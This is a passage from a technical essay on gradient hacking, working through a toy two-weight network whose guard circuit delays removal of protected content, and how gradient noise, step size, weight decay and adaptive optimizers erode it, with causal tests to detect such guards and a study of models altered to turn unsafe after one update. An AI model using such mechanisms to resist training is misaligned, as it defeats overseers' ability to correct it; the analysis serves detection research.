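The target for the second output is also 0. With half the squared error on each output, the loss is

L = a²/2 + g²(a − 1)²/2

and its slopes are

slope for a = a + g²(a − 1)

slope for g = g(a − 1)²

Suppose training starts from a = 1 and g = 3. The guard circuit contributes nothing at first, because the difference is zero, so the slope for a is 1 and a begins to fall. At a = 0.95 the guard contributes 9 × (−0.05), or −0.45, which cancels almost half of the training pressure. At a = 0.9 it contributes −0.9 and cancels all of it. In general, the slope for a is zero when

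a = g²/(1 + g²)

If g were fixed at 3, a would stay at 0.9 indefinitely. But the network is now making a small error on its second output, and reducing g also reduces that error. At the balance point, a − 1 equals −1/(1 + g²), so the slope for g is

g/(1 + g²)²

This is 0.03 at g = 3. The guard weight erodes slowly, and the balance point moves down with it.

To find how long this takes, it helps to treat training as continuous and measure time so that a weight with a slope of 1 changes by 1 per time unit. With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit is about 100 steps. If a keeps up with the balance point, the time that g takes to fall from 3 to a lower value G is the integral of (1 + g²)²/g between them:

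time = ln(3/G) + (9 − G²) + (81 − G⁴)/4

| Guard weight g | Balance value of a | Time units elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.86 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 21.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 26.4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 29.1 |

So a reaches 0.5 after about 29 time units. The exact figure is nearer 30 because a lags slightly behind the moving balance. In the unprotected control, with g = 0, a decays exponentially from 1 and reaches 0.5 after 0.69 units. The guard circuit therefore makes the content last about 42 times as long.

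The guard delays the removal of the content but does not prevent it. The network can stop changing only at a critical point, where every slope is zero. The slope for g is zero only if g = 0 or a = 1. If a = 1, the slope for a is 1, so there is no critical point with a = 1. If g = 0, the slope for a is zero only at a = 0. The only critical point is therefore a = g = 0, where the content and the guard are both gone and the loss is zero.

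A short experiment could easily miss this. The content loses only 0.1 in the 21.7 time units after it first settles at 0.9, then loses another 0.3 in just over seven. With a stronger guard, the decline would be even harder to notice. At g = 10, a settles at about 0.990 and takes about 2,600 time units to reach 0.5. An experimenter who stopped after 100 units would find that it had fallen by a further 0.0002. (A larger g also restricts the learning rates at which training stays stable, and weight decay would erode g faster.)

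The example also illustrates Gao's complaint in *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*. On the full loss surface, the point a = 0.9, g = 3 lies on the floor of a valley that slopes down to a = g = 0. Someone who plots the loss against a alone, with g fixed at 3, will find a minimum at 0.9 and may wrongly conclude that the guard has reshaped the loss.

### Why training acts on the guard too

Millidge's essay *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023 copy on the website of the AI company Conjecture) predicts this kind of erosion. It bases its argument on five properties of gradient descent.

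Most importantly, gradient descent updates every weight simultaneously, each according to its own effect on the loss, so no weight on a differentiable path to the output can block its own updates. In the two-weight network, g receives a gradient whenever a − 1 is not zero, which is also the only time the guard has any effect.

The second property is that each update follows the steepest descent. Other methods, such as genetic algorithms, only look for some change that improves the result, so one part of a network could get worse as long as another improved by more. Gradient descent doesn't allow such trades, and Millidge expects gradient hackers to show up much more clearly under methods that do.

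Plain gradient descent also has no memory, so a network cannot offset a higher loss now with a lower one later, or benefit from having had a low loss before. Many trainers use optimizers that keep running averages of past gradients, which gives training a limited memory, though not one that obviously helps a guard circuit.

The remaining two properties of gradient descent concern threats. Gradient descent is first-order, so it uses the effect of changing each weight separately and ignores how those changes interact. If a network contained a tripwire that would cause a huge loss when training altered a certain circuit, training would trigger it anyway and then optimise away the consequences. Gradient descent is also infinitesimal, so a cliff in the loss a short distance away doesn't affect it.

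From these properties, Millidge concludes that training acts against a gradient hacker in five places at once. It changes the hacker's inputs, internal circuitry and outputs. It also makes the part of the network that the hacker is manipulating less sensitive to what it receives, and reduces that part's influence on the loss.

The two-weight network's protection can erode only through g, because the subtraction and the reference value are fixed. Splitting g into two trainable weights makes the protection weaken faster. Suppose the second output is h × g × (a − 1), with h and g both starting at the square root of 3. Their product is still 3 and a still settles at 0.9, but training now reduces both h and g, so the product initially falls at 0.18 per time unit instead of 0.03. By the same balance calculation, a reaches 0.5 after about 7 time units instead of 29.

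Gradient descent acts on every part of the network at once, but it can still remove the guard slowly. Each weight changes at a rate set by its own slope, and when the guard circuit works well, the error that exposes it is small. Millidge says a gradient hacker probably cannot last long under ideal gradient descent. The two-weight network suggests this is too strong, at least for guards with few trainable parts, because the designer can make the delay as long as they like by increasing g. The network still supports his claim that the guard will eventually be removed.

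Millidge makes a similar exception for very flat regions, where a gradient hacker might survive for an entire training run. He points out that second-order optimizers, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, would remove much of this protection, so he thinks better optimizers make networks both more capable and safer. An experimenter can use such an optimizer to test for passive protection. If content disappears as soon as the optimizer compensates for flatness, the network was probably not doing much to keep it.

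### Check-and-fail and its critics

The worked example always fails slightly, which Hubinger's original proposal was meant to avoid. In that proposal, the network would check whether its objective satisfied some criterion and fail badly if it did not, so that any change to the objective would raise the loss. He acknowledged that gradient descent would probably remove the check if it ever actually made the network fail, so he wrote that the network had to avoid ever reaching that point.

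In *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, Ngo objected that the check has to have a threshold. He imagined an agent with a trait that training pushes in one direction because this improves the agent's score, and considered three ways the agent might respond. It could fail completely once the trait crossed a sharp threshold, fail by an amount that grew with the change, or fail completely with a probability that grew with the change.

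A penalty that starts at a sharp threshold does not change the slope of the loss before training crosses the threshold. Suppose the two-weight network's guard is replaced by a rule that adds 10 to the loss whenever a is below 0.95. At a = 1 the slope is still 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step takes a to 0.9, past the threshold. The extra loss is the same everywhere below 0.95, so the slope at 0.9 is still 0.9, and the next step takes a to 0.81. Training does not bounce back in this example, whereas Ngo expected it to cross the threshold repeatedly until something else changed. To turn training back, the penalty must increase as a falls further below the threshold, or the training algorithm must learn by comparing the rewards of different attempts.

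The network in the worked example fails by a growing amount. Ngo predicted that the trait would stay roughly where the penalty for failure balanced the benefit of further change, and that the agent would continue failing in small ways "until something else changes". In the two-weight network, g is what changes.

Ngo thought the probabilistic version would behave much like the sharp threshold. A reinforcement learning algorithm responds to the rewards an agent actually receives, not to its expected reward, so the chance that the agent will deliberately fail has no effect until it first does so.

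Ngo concluded that a commitment to fail cannot protect anything if the agent never has to carry it out. If the agent carries it out repeatedly, training will push the agent to change, most likely by weakening the commitment or by making the agent worse at noticing what training has done. Reducing g does both, because g is the only weight connecting the detected difference to the failure. Ngo added that these changes might be hard to make in an intelligent and determined agent, because many slightly altered versions of it could all agree that gradient hacking was a good idea and watch for changes. No hand-built toy network has a comparable safeguard.

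Hubinger thought that failing by a growing amount would work for the models that worried him most, those with almost perfect loss. It would work in this network if the target for the first output were 1 instead of 0. Both outputs would then be correct at a = 1, the slope for g would be zero, and the guard would pull a back after any small displacement. But the task would also pull a towards 1.

*Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* rejects check-and-fail on more basic grounds, and reports that Hubinger no longer endorsed the example by November 2022. It argues from the definition of a derivative that if increasing a weight by a tiny amount raises the loss, decreasing it by the same amount must lower the loss. A network therefore cannot perform worse in both directions, and a penalty that begins only after some larger change has no effect on the gradient.

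The claim about larger changes is right, and it is why the sharp threshold fails. The claim about both directions holds where the slope is not zero, but fails at a strict minimum, where the slope is zero and the loss rises on either side. For example, the function (a − 1)² is 0 at a = 1 and 0.01 at both 0.9 and 1.1. With a guard of this shape, every small change increases the guard's own part of the loss.

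The argument is still right that such a guard exerts no force at exactly a = 1, so it cannot cancel training pressure until the content has moved. In the worked example, the content moves by 0.1, and the guard then balances the pressure for as long as g lasts. A smooth guard can therefore hold content close to its original position for a while, but not exactly in place.

The argument also assumes that the loss is differentiable, with the corner of a rectified unit as a minor exception. But a guard could sit exactly at a corner. Suppose the two-weight network is trained on absolute error instead of squared error, so that the loss is |a| + |g(a − 1)|. With g = 3, the slope for a is −2 just below 1 and 4 just above it, so continuous training holds a at exactly 1. The slope for g is zero there, so the guard doesn't erode, even though a = g = 0 would give zero loss. With steps of finite size,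 a jumps back and forth across the corner and g shrinks slightly each time, so the guard only delays a's fall toward 0.

### Five causal tests

To show that a guard circuit causes the protection, an experimenter has to intervene on the network and retrain it. The table lists five interventions and the expected result of each. Together, they distinguish a guard circuit from the other sources of protection.

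| Intervention | Protection by wiring or training code | Passive weight settings | Guard circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the supposed guard | Content survives | Content is lost | Content is lost |
| Keep the architecture but randomise the guard's weights | Content survives | Content is lost | Content is lost |
| Remove every stop-gradient | Content is lost, if a stop-gradient protected it | Content survives | Content survives |
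| Build the same computation in another architecture | Content is usually lost | Varies | Content survives |
| Patch the guard's activations | No effect | No effect | Content moves to a predictable new value |

Ablation is the simplest test. When the experimenter removes the supposed guard, the content should disappear as fast as it does in the unprotected control. In the worked example, a halves in 0.69 time units once g is set to zero. The disconnected layer proposed in the replies to *Challenge* fails this test. But ablation can mislead, because removing part of a network may damage the protected content directly or increase the training pressure on it. The experimenter should also remove a part of similar size that is unrelated to the guard and check that the content remains.

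Randomising the guard's weights while keeping every connection tests whether the wiring alone can protect the content. If the content survives for most random values, the protection is architectural. The two-weight network gives a mixed result. When g is a random number between −1 and 1, the balance value is at most 0.5, and a falls to 0.5 in less than 1.5 time units. But any large g, positive or negative, protects the content well, because only the square of g matters. The network doesn't need a carefully chosen g because the designer has wired in the reference value, so the protection is partly architectural.

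The third intervention removes every stop-gradient, so gradients reach all parts of the network. To be thorough, the experimenter should also replace any staircase functions built into the code with smooth ones and train at higher numerical precision. Protection that depends on the network's computation should survive these changes. GRAFT's shielded adapter would lose its protection, which consists of the training code withholding updates. The two-weight network has no explicit stop-gradient, but its fixed reference value has a similar effect. Making that value trainable raises the separate problem of what else the guard could protect.

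Rebuilding the same computation in another architecture would show whether the protection depends on an unusual component. Gao described a design with this dependence that nearly works in an attention layer. Such a layer passes on information according to how well one list of numbers, the query, matches another, the key. In Gao's design, the query would be the malicious subnetwork's prediction, the key its target, and the information passed on the honest subnetwork's output, so a better prediction would let more of the honest output through. This would work only if the layer first scaled queries and keys to unit length, and Gao conceded that the design was not reliable across architectures.

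The duration of the protection is likely to vary between architectures even when the guard is genuine. For example, writing g as a product of two weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged but cuts the protection from 29 time units to about 7. The rebuilt network should still keep the content much longer than its own unprotected control.

None of these four interventions reliably separates a guard circuit from passive weights. Replacing the weights behind the negative values in Pope's network with ordinary random ones would probably let it learn the sine curve again, so the network would appear to pass both the ablation and randomisation tests. Activation patching, which replaces or alters an activation while the network is running, can tell a guard from passive weights. If a guard responds to the content, giving it a false reading of the content should make it hold the content in the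 wrong place.

In the worked example, the experimenter could add 0.3 at every training step to the value of a that the guard receives, without altering the first output. The guard would then compute a + 0.3 − 1, which is zero at a = 0.7. With g = 3, a should settle near 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 instead of 0.9. A result close to this would be strong evidence that the comparison causes the protection. Adding a small amount to the inputs of Pope's saturated units would leave those inputs negative, so the network's output would not change.

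### Why outputs cannot certify protection

These tests require access to the inside of the network because its outputs before training don't show whether it has protection. In the two-weight network, when a = 1, the second output is g × 0, so the outputs are 1 and 0 whether g is 3 or 0. The protected network (g = 3) and the unprotected control (g = 0) therefore start with the same loss, but after one time unit of training, a is about 0.9 in the protected network and 0.37 in the control.

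Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. They call a model aligned if it never gives a response from a forbidden list, and robustly aligned if it stays aligned after one gradient step of any size on a given dataset. They showed that, under mild conditions, no test based only on inputs and outputs can certify robust alignment, however many queries it uses.

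Their proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. They multiply the first of two successive layers by an invertible matrix A and the second by the inverse of A. The two changes cancel, so the outputs are the same for every input. But the gradients are different, and with enough hidden units they can choose A so that one training step produces a forbidden response.

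A network with two weights, u and v, is enough to show the principle. Its output is v × u × x. For x = 1, the output is 1 both when u = 1 and v = 1 and when u = 10 and v = 0.1. Suppose we train both versions for one step on x = 1 with a target of 0, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. In the first version, both weights become 0.9 and the output falls to 0.81. In the second, u becomes 9.99, v becomes −0.9, and the output falls to −8.99.

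Bakman and colleagues also trained language models to behave well before an update and badly after one. Each round of training included a simulated gradient step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, one such version of Llama 3.2 3B had a safety score of 0.954 before the update and 0.085 after a single real step on those examples. The original model's score hardly changed, from 0.975 to 0.973. When the update used mathematics problems instead, the altered model still scored 0.923. The effect did not appear in models trained and tested with a step size ten times smaller.

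Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. The proof also requires an altered model to match the original exactly on every input, and their altered language models do not. They were studying how behaviour can change suddenly, whereas a gradient hacker prevents a change. The proof applies to both cases, because a certificate of protection would have to show that some behaviour survives an update.

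An experimenter can get around this limit by retraining a copy of the network and watching its outputs, but this shows only whether the content survives. The output of Pope's network stayed flat in every retraining run he reported, but he could not tell why from those runs alone.

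## Persistence under noisy gradients, finite steps and weight decay

The lifetimes calculated for the two-weight network assume continuous-time training on one unchanging example, with no weight decay. A guard that would last a million steps without noise or weight decay may last only a small fraction of that with them.

### Gradient noise and drift

A weight's gradient can be zero on every example or zero only on average. If a weight has no effect on the loss for any example, every minibatch gives it a gradient of zero and SGD does not change it. But suppose the gradient is 1 on half the examples and −1 on the other half. The gradient on the whole dataset is still zero, but SGD with minibatches of one example moves the weight at every step.

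If those gradients are the same wherever the weight is, the loss is flat in that direction and nothing brings the weight back. The random steps partly cancel, so the distance grows with the square root of their number:

typical drift = rate × noise × √steps

Here "noise" is the standard deviation of the minibatch gradient. With a learning rate of 0.01 and noise of 1, a weight typically drifts by 1 in 10,000 steps, which is enough to erase a protected value of 1. Minibatches of 100 examples reduce both the noise and the drift over 10,000 steps to 0.1, but the drift still reaches about 1 after a million steps.

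Curvature limits this drift. The curvature, h, is the rate at which the slope changes as the weight moves. If h is positive, a weight that moves away from the minimum meets a slope that pushes it back. Its typical distance from the minimum then stops growing and settles at

√(rate × noise² / (h × (2 − rate × h)))

With h = 1 and the same rate and noise as before, this is about 0.07, however long training lasts.

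*How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) defines a fixed point as a setting of the weights where the update is zero for every possible minibatch. Such points do not always exist, but they do in networks with enough weights to fit every training example exactly, because no example then has an error to correct. A gradient hacker that resists training pressure will usually leave errors on some examples, so it has to withstand gradient noise.

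The two-weight network has no noise, because its input and targets never change. Making the target for the first output 1 or −1 with equal probability, instead of always 0, adds noise of size 1 to the slope for a without changing the average slope. With g = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, a then varies around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

This variation hardly threatens the content directly, but it weakens the guard. The slope for g is g(a − 1)², and the average of (a − 1)² rises from 0.01 to 0.02, so g initially erodes twice as fast. The noise in a has this effect even though it averages to zero, because the slope depends on the square of the gap between a and 1. By the same calculation as before, the balance value of a reaches 0.5 after about 190 steps instead of 290.

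### How large a step a guard can survive

Near a minimum with curvature h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − rate × h. The distance shrinks only if this number lies between −1 and 1, so a minimum is stable only if

rate × h < 2

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the rule with a curvature of 20. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by −0.8, so the weight jumps from one side to the other but gets closer each time. At 0.11, each step multiplies the distance by −1.2, so the weight still switches sides but each jump takes it farther away.

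In the two-weight network, the curvature in the direction of a is 1 + g². A larger g protects the content for longer but also makes the loss more sharply curved, so the rate limits how strong the guard can be. At a rate of 0.1, 1 + g² must stay below 20, so g² must stay below 19. At 0.01, the limit for g² is 199. The time that a takes to reach 0.5 from a starting value of g is about

time = ln g + (g² − 1) + (g⁴ − 1)/4

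At g² = 19 this gives 109 time units, or about 1,100 steps at a rate of 0.1. At g² = 199 it gives 10,100 time units, or about a million steps at a rate of 0.01. The strongest stable guard therefore lasts almost a thousand times as many steps when the rate is ten times smaller, so a designer can get a large step count just by choosing a small rate.

The stability limit also depends on the optimizer. Many training setups use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Cohen and colleagues give the limits for two common versions, Polyak and Nesterov momentum. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum setting of 0.9, the limit is a curvature of 38 for Polyak but only about 13.6 for Nesterov. A guard with g² = 15 would therefore be stable under plain gradient descent and Polyak momentum, but unstable under Nesterov.

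### What happens beyond the limit

Training can settle even when the guard is initially too strong for the learning rate. If the two-weight network starts from a = 1 and g = 5 at a rate of 0.1, the curvature is 26, above the limit of 20. The next values of a are 0.90, 1.06, 0.80, 1.21, 0.57, 1.57 and 0.06. These swings make (a − 1)² large, so g falls quickly. After 12 steps, g is about 3.2, the curvature is about 11, and a is settling near 0.91.

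The value of a first fell below 0.5 on the seventh step, the same step as in the unprotected control, although the end of this short run alone would suggest that the guard had worked. The guard has also lost most of its strength, and from g = 3.2 it will last only about another 350 steps. In continuous training, a guard starting at g = 5 would have lasted the equivalent of about 1,800 steps. A still stronger guard can be harmful. With g = 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weights diverge within a few steps, although the same starting strength preserved the content for 2,600 time units in continuous training.

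Cohen and colleagues found a similar kind of self-correction in ordinary networks trained on the whole dataset at every step. The sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction, tended to rise until it reached 2/rate and then hovered at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. When they reduced the rate partway through training, the sharpness immediately began to rise again, so the rate had been holding it down.

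So a sharp guard inside a larger network might not cause any visible failure. Training could instead reduce the sharpness, and weakening the guard may be the easiest way to do that.

How far the curvature drops depends on the loss. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function on which training ends with the sharpness just below 2/rate. They note that training on many other simple problems ends with the sharpness much further below 2/rate, as it does for the two-weight network here.

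Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that under SGD the sharpness on the whole dataset settles below 2/rate, and lower still for smaller batches. The "batch sharpness", which is the average curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient, settles at 2/rate instead. An experimenter who measures only the sharpness on the whole dataset may therefore think that a guard is below its limit when it has already reached it.

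Andreyev and Beneventano also distinguish two causes of oscillation. Gradient noise can keep a weight moving even where the loss is nearly flat, and steps that are too large for the curvature can make it overshoot. To tell which is happening, an experimenter can increase the learning rate or reduce the batch size. Oscillations due to noise widen and settle again, whereas those due to curvature grow until the loss spikes. In the noisy two-weight network at g = 3, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.15 increases the standard deviation of a from 0.10 to 0.17. Raising it above 0.2 makes the balance point unstable.

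### When the guard acts on only some examples

With minibatches, the average curvature is not enough to determine stability. If each step uses one example, it multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − rate × that example's curvature. Wu and colleagues averaged the square of this multiplier over the dataset and obtained the condition

(1 − rate × h)² + rate² × s² ≤ 1

where h is the average curvature and s is the standard deviation of the curvature from one example to another, which they call the non-uniformity. For minibatches of B examples from a dataset of n, they multiply the second term by (n − B)/(B(n − 1)). In a large dataset this is roughly 1/B.

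They illustrate the condition with a loss that has two equally good minima, at x = 0 and x = 1, and a dataset of two examples. At x = 0, both examples have a curvature of 2. At x = 1, their curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8, which also average 2. (The paper prints some of these curvatures at half their true size, but its conclusion is correct.) At a learning rate of 0.7, gradient descent on both examples together is stable at either minimum. SGD on one example at a time is stable at x = 0, but near x = 1 each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by either 0.86 or −1.66. The left side of the condition is about 1.75 at x = 1, and SGD always escaped from there and ended at x = 0.

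This is a problem for guards that respond to only a few inputs. Suppose the guard in the two-weight network acts on one example in ten, with ten times the effect on the loss. At g = 3 the average curvature is still 10, but it is 1 on nine of every ten examples and 91 on the other, so s is 27. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, the left side of the condition is about 7.3. In a large dataset, the balance point is stable only if the minibatches contain at least eight examples, so tests that compute each gradient on the whole dataset would not reveal the failure.

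Wu and colleagues observed the same dependence on batch size in ordinary networks. They used gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 to train one network on 1,000 images of clothing and another on the same images plus 200 with random labels. The networks reached minima with non-uniformities of 45.2 and 51.7, respectively. According to Wu and colleagues' theory, SGD can remain at a minimum only if its non-uniformity is at most about 10 for minibatches of one example, 20 for minibatches of four and 100 for minibatches of a hundred. When the researchers switched to SGD at the same learning rate, both networks left their minima with minibatches of one or four. The second network stayed at its minimum with minibatches of a hundred.

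Wu and colleagues' condition uses an average over all possible runs, which a few very bad runs can dominate. If each step multiplies the distance by 0.5 or −1.4 with equal probability, the average squared distance grows by about 10% per step. But one step of each kind together reduces the distance to 0.7 times its original size, so most runs converge. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) uses a condition for SGD that reflects this typical behaviour. In one dimension, it requires the average logarithm of the multiplier's size to be negative. A guard can meet this condition but not Wu and colleagues', so it may survive in most runs and fail badly in a few.

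Protecting several values at once could be harder still. According to *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), SGD tends to settle in minima where the curvatures in all directions add up to no more than 2 divided by the learning rate, however large the network is. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. Ten guards with a curvature of 10 each would exceed it, although gradient descent on the whole dataset would be stable with all of them. The result applies to global minima, and a gradient hacker may not be at one, so it is only a rough guide.

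### Weight decay

Weight decay removes the same fraction of a weight at every step, rate × decay, so a weight with no gradient to support it halves in about

ln 2 / (rate × decay) steps

At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient halves in about 6,900 steps. A network that relies on a flat loss to protect its content will therefore lose that content if the trainer uses weight decay for long enough.

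Peter Barnett suggested that a network could cancel weight decay if its loss included the term

−(decay/2) × (sum of squared weights)

The gradient of this term with respect to a weight w is −decay × w, and weight decay adds decay × w, so the total is zero. Barnett thought a network would find this difficult to achieve, but that an approximation might reduce the effect of decay.

Even an exact version would not hold a weight in place. With a decay of 0.01 and a weight of 2, the loss contributes −0.02 to the gradient and weight decay contributes +0.02. If noise moves the weight to 2.1, the contributions become −0.021 and +0.021, which also cancel. The total is flat everywhere, so nothing pushes the weight back and it can drift. The cancellation also depends on the decay setting. If the trainer doubled the decay to 0.02, the weight would shrink as it would in an unprotected network with a decay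 of 0.01.

To hold a weight at a protected value w*, the base loss must satisfy two conditions:

gradient at w* = −decay × w*

curvature at w* + decay > 0

The first condition stops the weight at w*, and the second brings it back if it moves. For example, the loss (w − 2.02)²/2 holds a weight at 2 when the decay is 0.01. At 2, the gradient of the loss is −0.02, which cancels the decay. At 2.1, the loss and the decay together give a slope of 0.101, which pushes the weight back down. The minimum of the base loss must be slightly beyond the protected value, by an amount that depends on the decay setting. In a network with many weights, the total curvature must be positive in every direction.

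The two-weight network cannot meet these conditions because of g. When g is positive, the loss pushes it towards zero, and so does weight decay. At a rate of 0.01, adding a decay of 0.01 to g alone reduces the life of the strongest stable guard from about a million steps to about 16,000. The time in units is now the integral of

1 / (g/(1 + g²)² + decay × g)

from g = 1 to the starting value, which is about 157 for g² = 199.

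The drop is so large because a strong guard makes only a tiny error. At g² = 199, the loss contributes a slope of about 0.00035 for g, whereas weight decay contributes 0.14, 400 times as much. Doubling the starting value of g multiplies a strong guard's lifetime by almost 16 without decay, but adds only about 69 time units with a decay of 0.01. The following table shows the longest lifetimes that the step-size limit allows, counting the content as lost when a reaches 0.5.

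| Rate | Decay on g | Limit for g² at the start | Steps with guard | Steps in unprotected control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 19 | 1,100 | 7 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 19 | 450 | 7 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 199 | 1,010,000 | 69 | 14,600 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 199 | 15,700 | 69 | 230 |

In principle, weight decay also lowers the limit on curvature from 2/rate to 2/rate − decay, which makes almost no difference in this example. The effect can be much larger in real networks. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected network with the rate and decay both set to 0.02. The formula predicts that sharpness will settle at 99.98, but it settled at about 80. Training still showed the usual oscillations, so a sharpness well below the formula's limit does not show that a network is stable.

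Some architectures reduce the effect of weight decay. Gao complained in *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* that batch normalisation completely breaks weight decay. A batch normalisation layer rescales its inputs to a standard size, so shrinking all the weights that feed into it barely changes its output. If protected behaviour survives weight decay for this reason, we should attribute its survival to the architecture.

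### Noise that attracts weights to simpler settings

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stochastic Collapse* that gradient noise can pull parts of a network towards simpler settings, even when these have a higher loss. They studied invariant sets, which are sets of weight settings that SGD cannot leave once it enters them. For example, a rectified unit whose weights and bias are all zero contributes nothing to the network's output. Like the units in Payor's all-zero network, it receives no gradient, so SGD alone cannot change it.

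The attraction occurs because the noise shrinks as the weights approach such a set. Suppose noise multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.5 at each step, with equal probability. Although the average multiplier is 1, one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.75, so ten of each shrink it to about 6% of its original size. Its random movements shrink with it, so it tends to stay near zero.

For a single weight with an invariant point at zero, Chen and colleagues found that the point attracts SGD if

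loss curvature at 0 + ½ × noise curvature at 0 > 0

The noise curvature measures how quickly the noise grows as the weight moves away from zero, and it is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If the loss curvature is −0.1, zero is a local maximum, and training without noise would move the weight away from it. With a noise curvature of 0.3, the loss curvature plus half the noise curvature is 0.05, so SGD pulls the weight to zero anyway. Doubling the batch size halves the noise curvature, which lowers the sum to −0.025, and the weight can escape. Chen and colleagues also found signs of this collapse in trained deep networks, where some units had vanished and others had become copies of each other.

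The units in a guard circuit could disappear in this way. Even if the gradient on the whole dataset supports the guard, noise could still remove it, particularly with a high learning rate and small minibatches.

Stochastic collapse could also produce a false positive. If the protected content is a weight of zero, gradient noise might hold it there against training pressure even without the guard. The unprotected control could show this. Changing the batch size is another check, because larger minibatches should weaken protection that comes from noise but help a guard that works by restoring the content.

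### Clipping, cancellation and adaptive optimizers

In *Gradient hacking extremely difficult*, Millidge lists several ways in which practical training falls short of ideal gradient descent, including gradient clipping, cancellation within minibatches, poor conditioning, and places where the network is not differentiable, such as stop-gradients.

Gradient clipping limits the size of each update to keep training numerically stable. Millidge suggested that a gradient hacker could make its weights so large relative to this limit that training would take a very long time to change them. For instance, if the largest possible gradient is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, a weight of 1,000 needs at least 50,000 steps to halve. But weight decay is proportional to the weight, and trainers normally apply it after clipping, so the limit doesn't apply to it. With a decay coefficient of 0.01 and the same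 learning rate, decay alone halves the weight in about 6,900 steps, however large it is.

To cancel gradients within a minibatch, a gradient hacker would have to raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others so that the effects on its own weights average out. It would also have to control which examples appear together, because the cancellation is only approximate if the trainer draws minibatches at random. Suppose half of the examples give the protected weight a gradient of 1 and the other half give it −1. A random minibatch of 100 will rarely contain exactly 50 of each, so the average gradient typically misses zero by about 0.1 and the weight drifts.

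Millidge thought cancellation would be the only item on his list that was hard to detect. Trainers already know where the stop-gradients are, can see when clipping keeps affecting the same weights, and can measure curvature. In a toy network, cancellation is also easy to detect, because the experimenter can compute each example's gradient and look for large values that average to nearly zero.

Poor conditioning means the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, so no single learning rate suits them all. The two-weight network depends on this. At g² = 199, the high curvature in a forces the trainer to use small steps, and g then hardly moves because its slope is so small. Adaptive optimizers largely remove this advantage by dividing each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as fast as one with a large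 gradient.

With an adaptive optimizer at a learning rate of 0.01, g could move by about 0.01 per step and fall from 14.1 to 1 in as few as 1,300 steps. Plain gradient descent without weight decay would need a million steps. In the control, which has no guard, the content would also halve in about 50 steps instead of 69. The guard's advantage over the control would therefore fall from a factor of about 14,600 to perhaps 26.

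How an adaptive optimizer applies weight decay also matters. The trainer can add a penalty on squared weights to the loss, and the optimizer then rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient. Or the trainer can shrink the weights directly, without this rescaling, which is called decoupled weight decay. Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2020), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, describe the decoupled version as increasingly popular and cite earlier evidence that it can work better with adaptive optimizers. Saether and colleagues call AdamW, an adaptive optimizer with decoupled decay, the standard choice for pretraining.

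A guard that exactly balances ordinary weight decay will not balance decoupled weight decay. In the example where the loss was (w − 2.02)²/2, the gradient at 2 was −0.02. An adaptive optimizer would rescale this steady gradient to about −1, while the decay would still contribute only 0.02. The weight would rise until it hovered near 2.02, which is a small error. Barnett's cancelling loss would do much worse, because its gradient never changes sign. The rescaled gradient would push the weight up until the decay term also reached 1, which happens at a weight of about 100 when the decay coefficient is 0.01.

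### Convergent and nonconvergent gradient hackers

A guard may protect its content permanently or only delay the content's removal. Gao's classification in *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* separates these cases. A convergent gradient hacker ends up at a local minimum of the base loss that also suits its own objective. A nonconvergent gradient hacker exploits a weakness in the optimizer to avoid reaching a minimum. A third kind, which Gao called nonstationary, covers cases such as reinforcement learning, where the loss changes during training.

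Gao illustrated the convergent kind with a hypothetical loss with two minima. At the better one, the model always gives the best output and the loss is 0. At the other, it gives the best output 99% of the time and does something extremely dangerous the other 1%, for a loss of 0.1. If training ends at the second minimum, it might be reasonable to say the model is gradient hacking.

For a convergent claim, the experimenter should slightly displace the weights, including the guard's own, and see whether training restores both the protected content and the guard. In the two-weight network, the weight a returns to its balance point after a small displacement, but g never recovers if it falls from 3 to 2.9. When training includes weight decay, the relevant minimum is that of the base loss plus the decay term.

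Gao suspected that large networks rarely get stuck in very bad local minima, because they have so many directions in which the loss could fall. A toy network has few such directions, so a convergent toy gradient hacker could persist only because the network is small. The designer can check this by adding trainable weights, for instance by making a fixed connection in the guard trainable, and repeating the displacement test.

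The two-weight network is nonconvergent, because its content survives only while training slowly approaches a = g = 0. Gao's other possible mechanisms for nonconvergence include rounding errors, a loss with abrupt changes in slope, and learning rates that keep the weights oscillating around a minimum. He did not expect oscillation to matter much, because he thought settings close to a harmless minimum were unlikely to be malicious.

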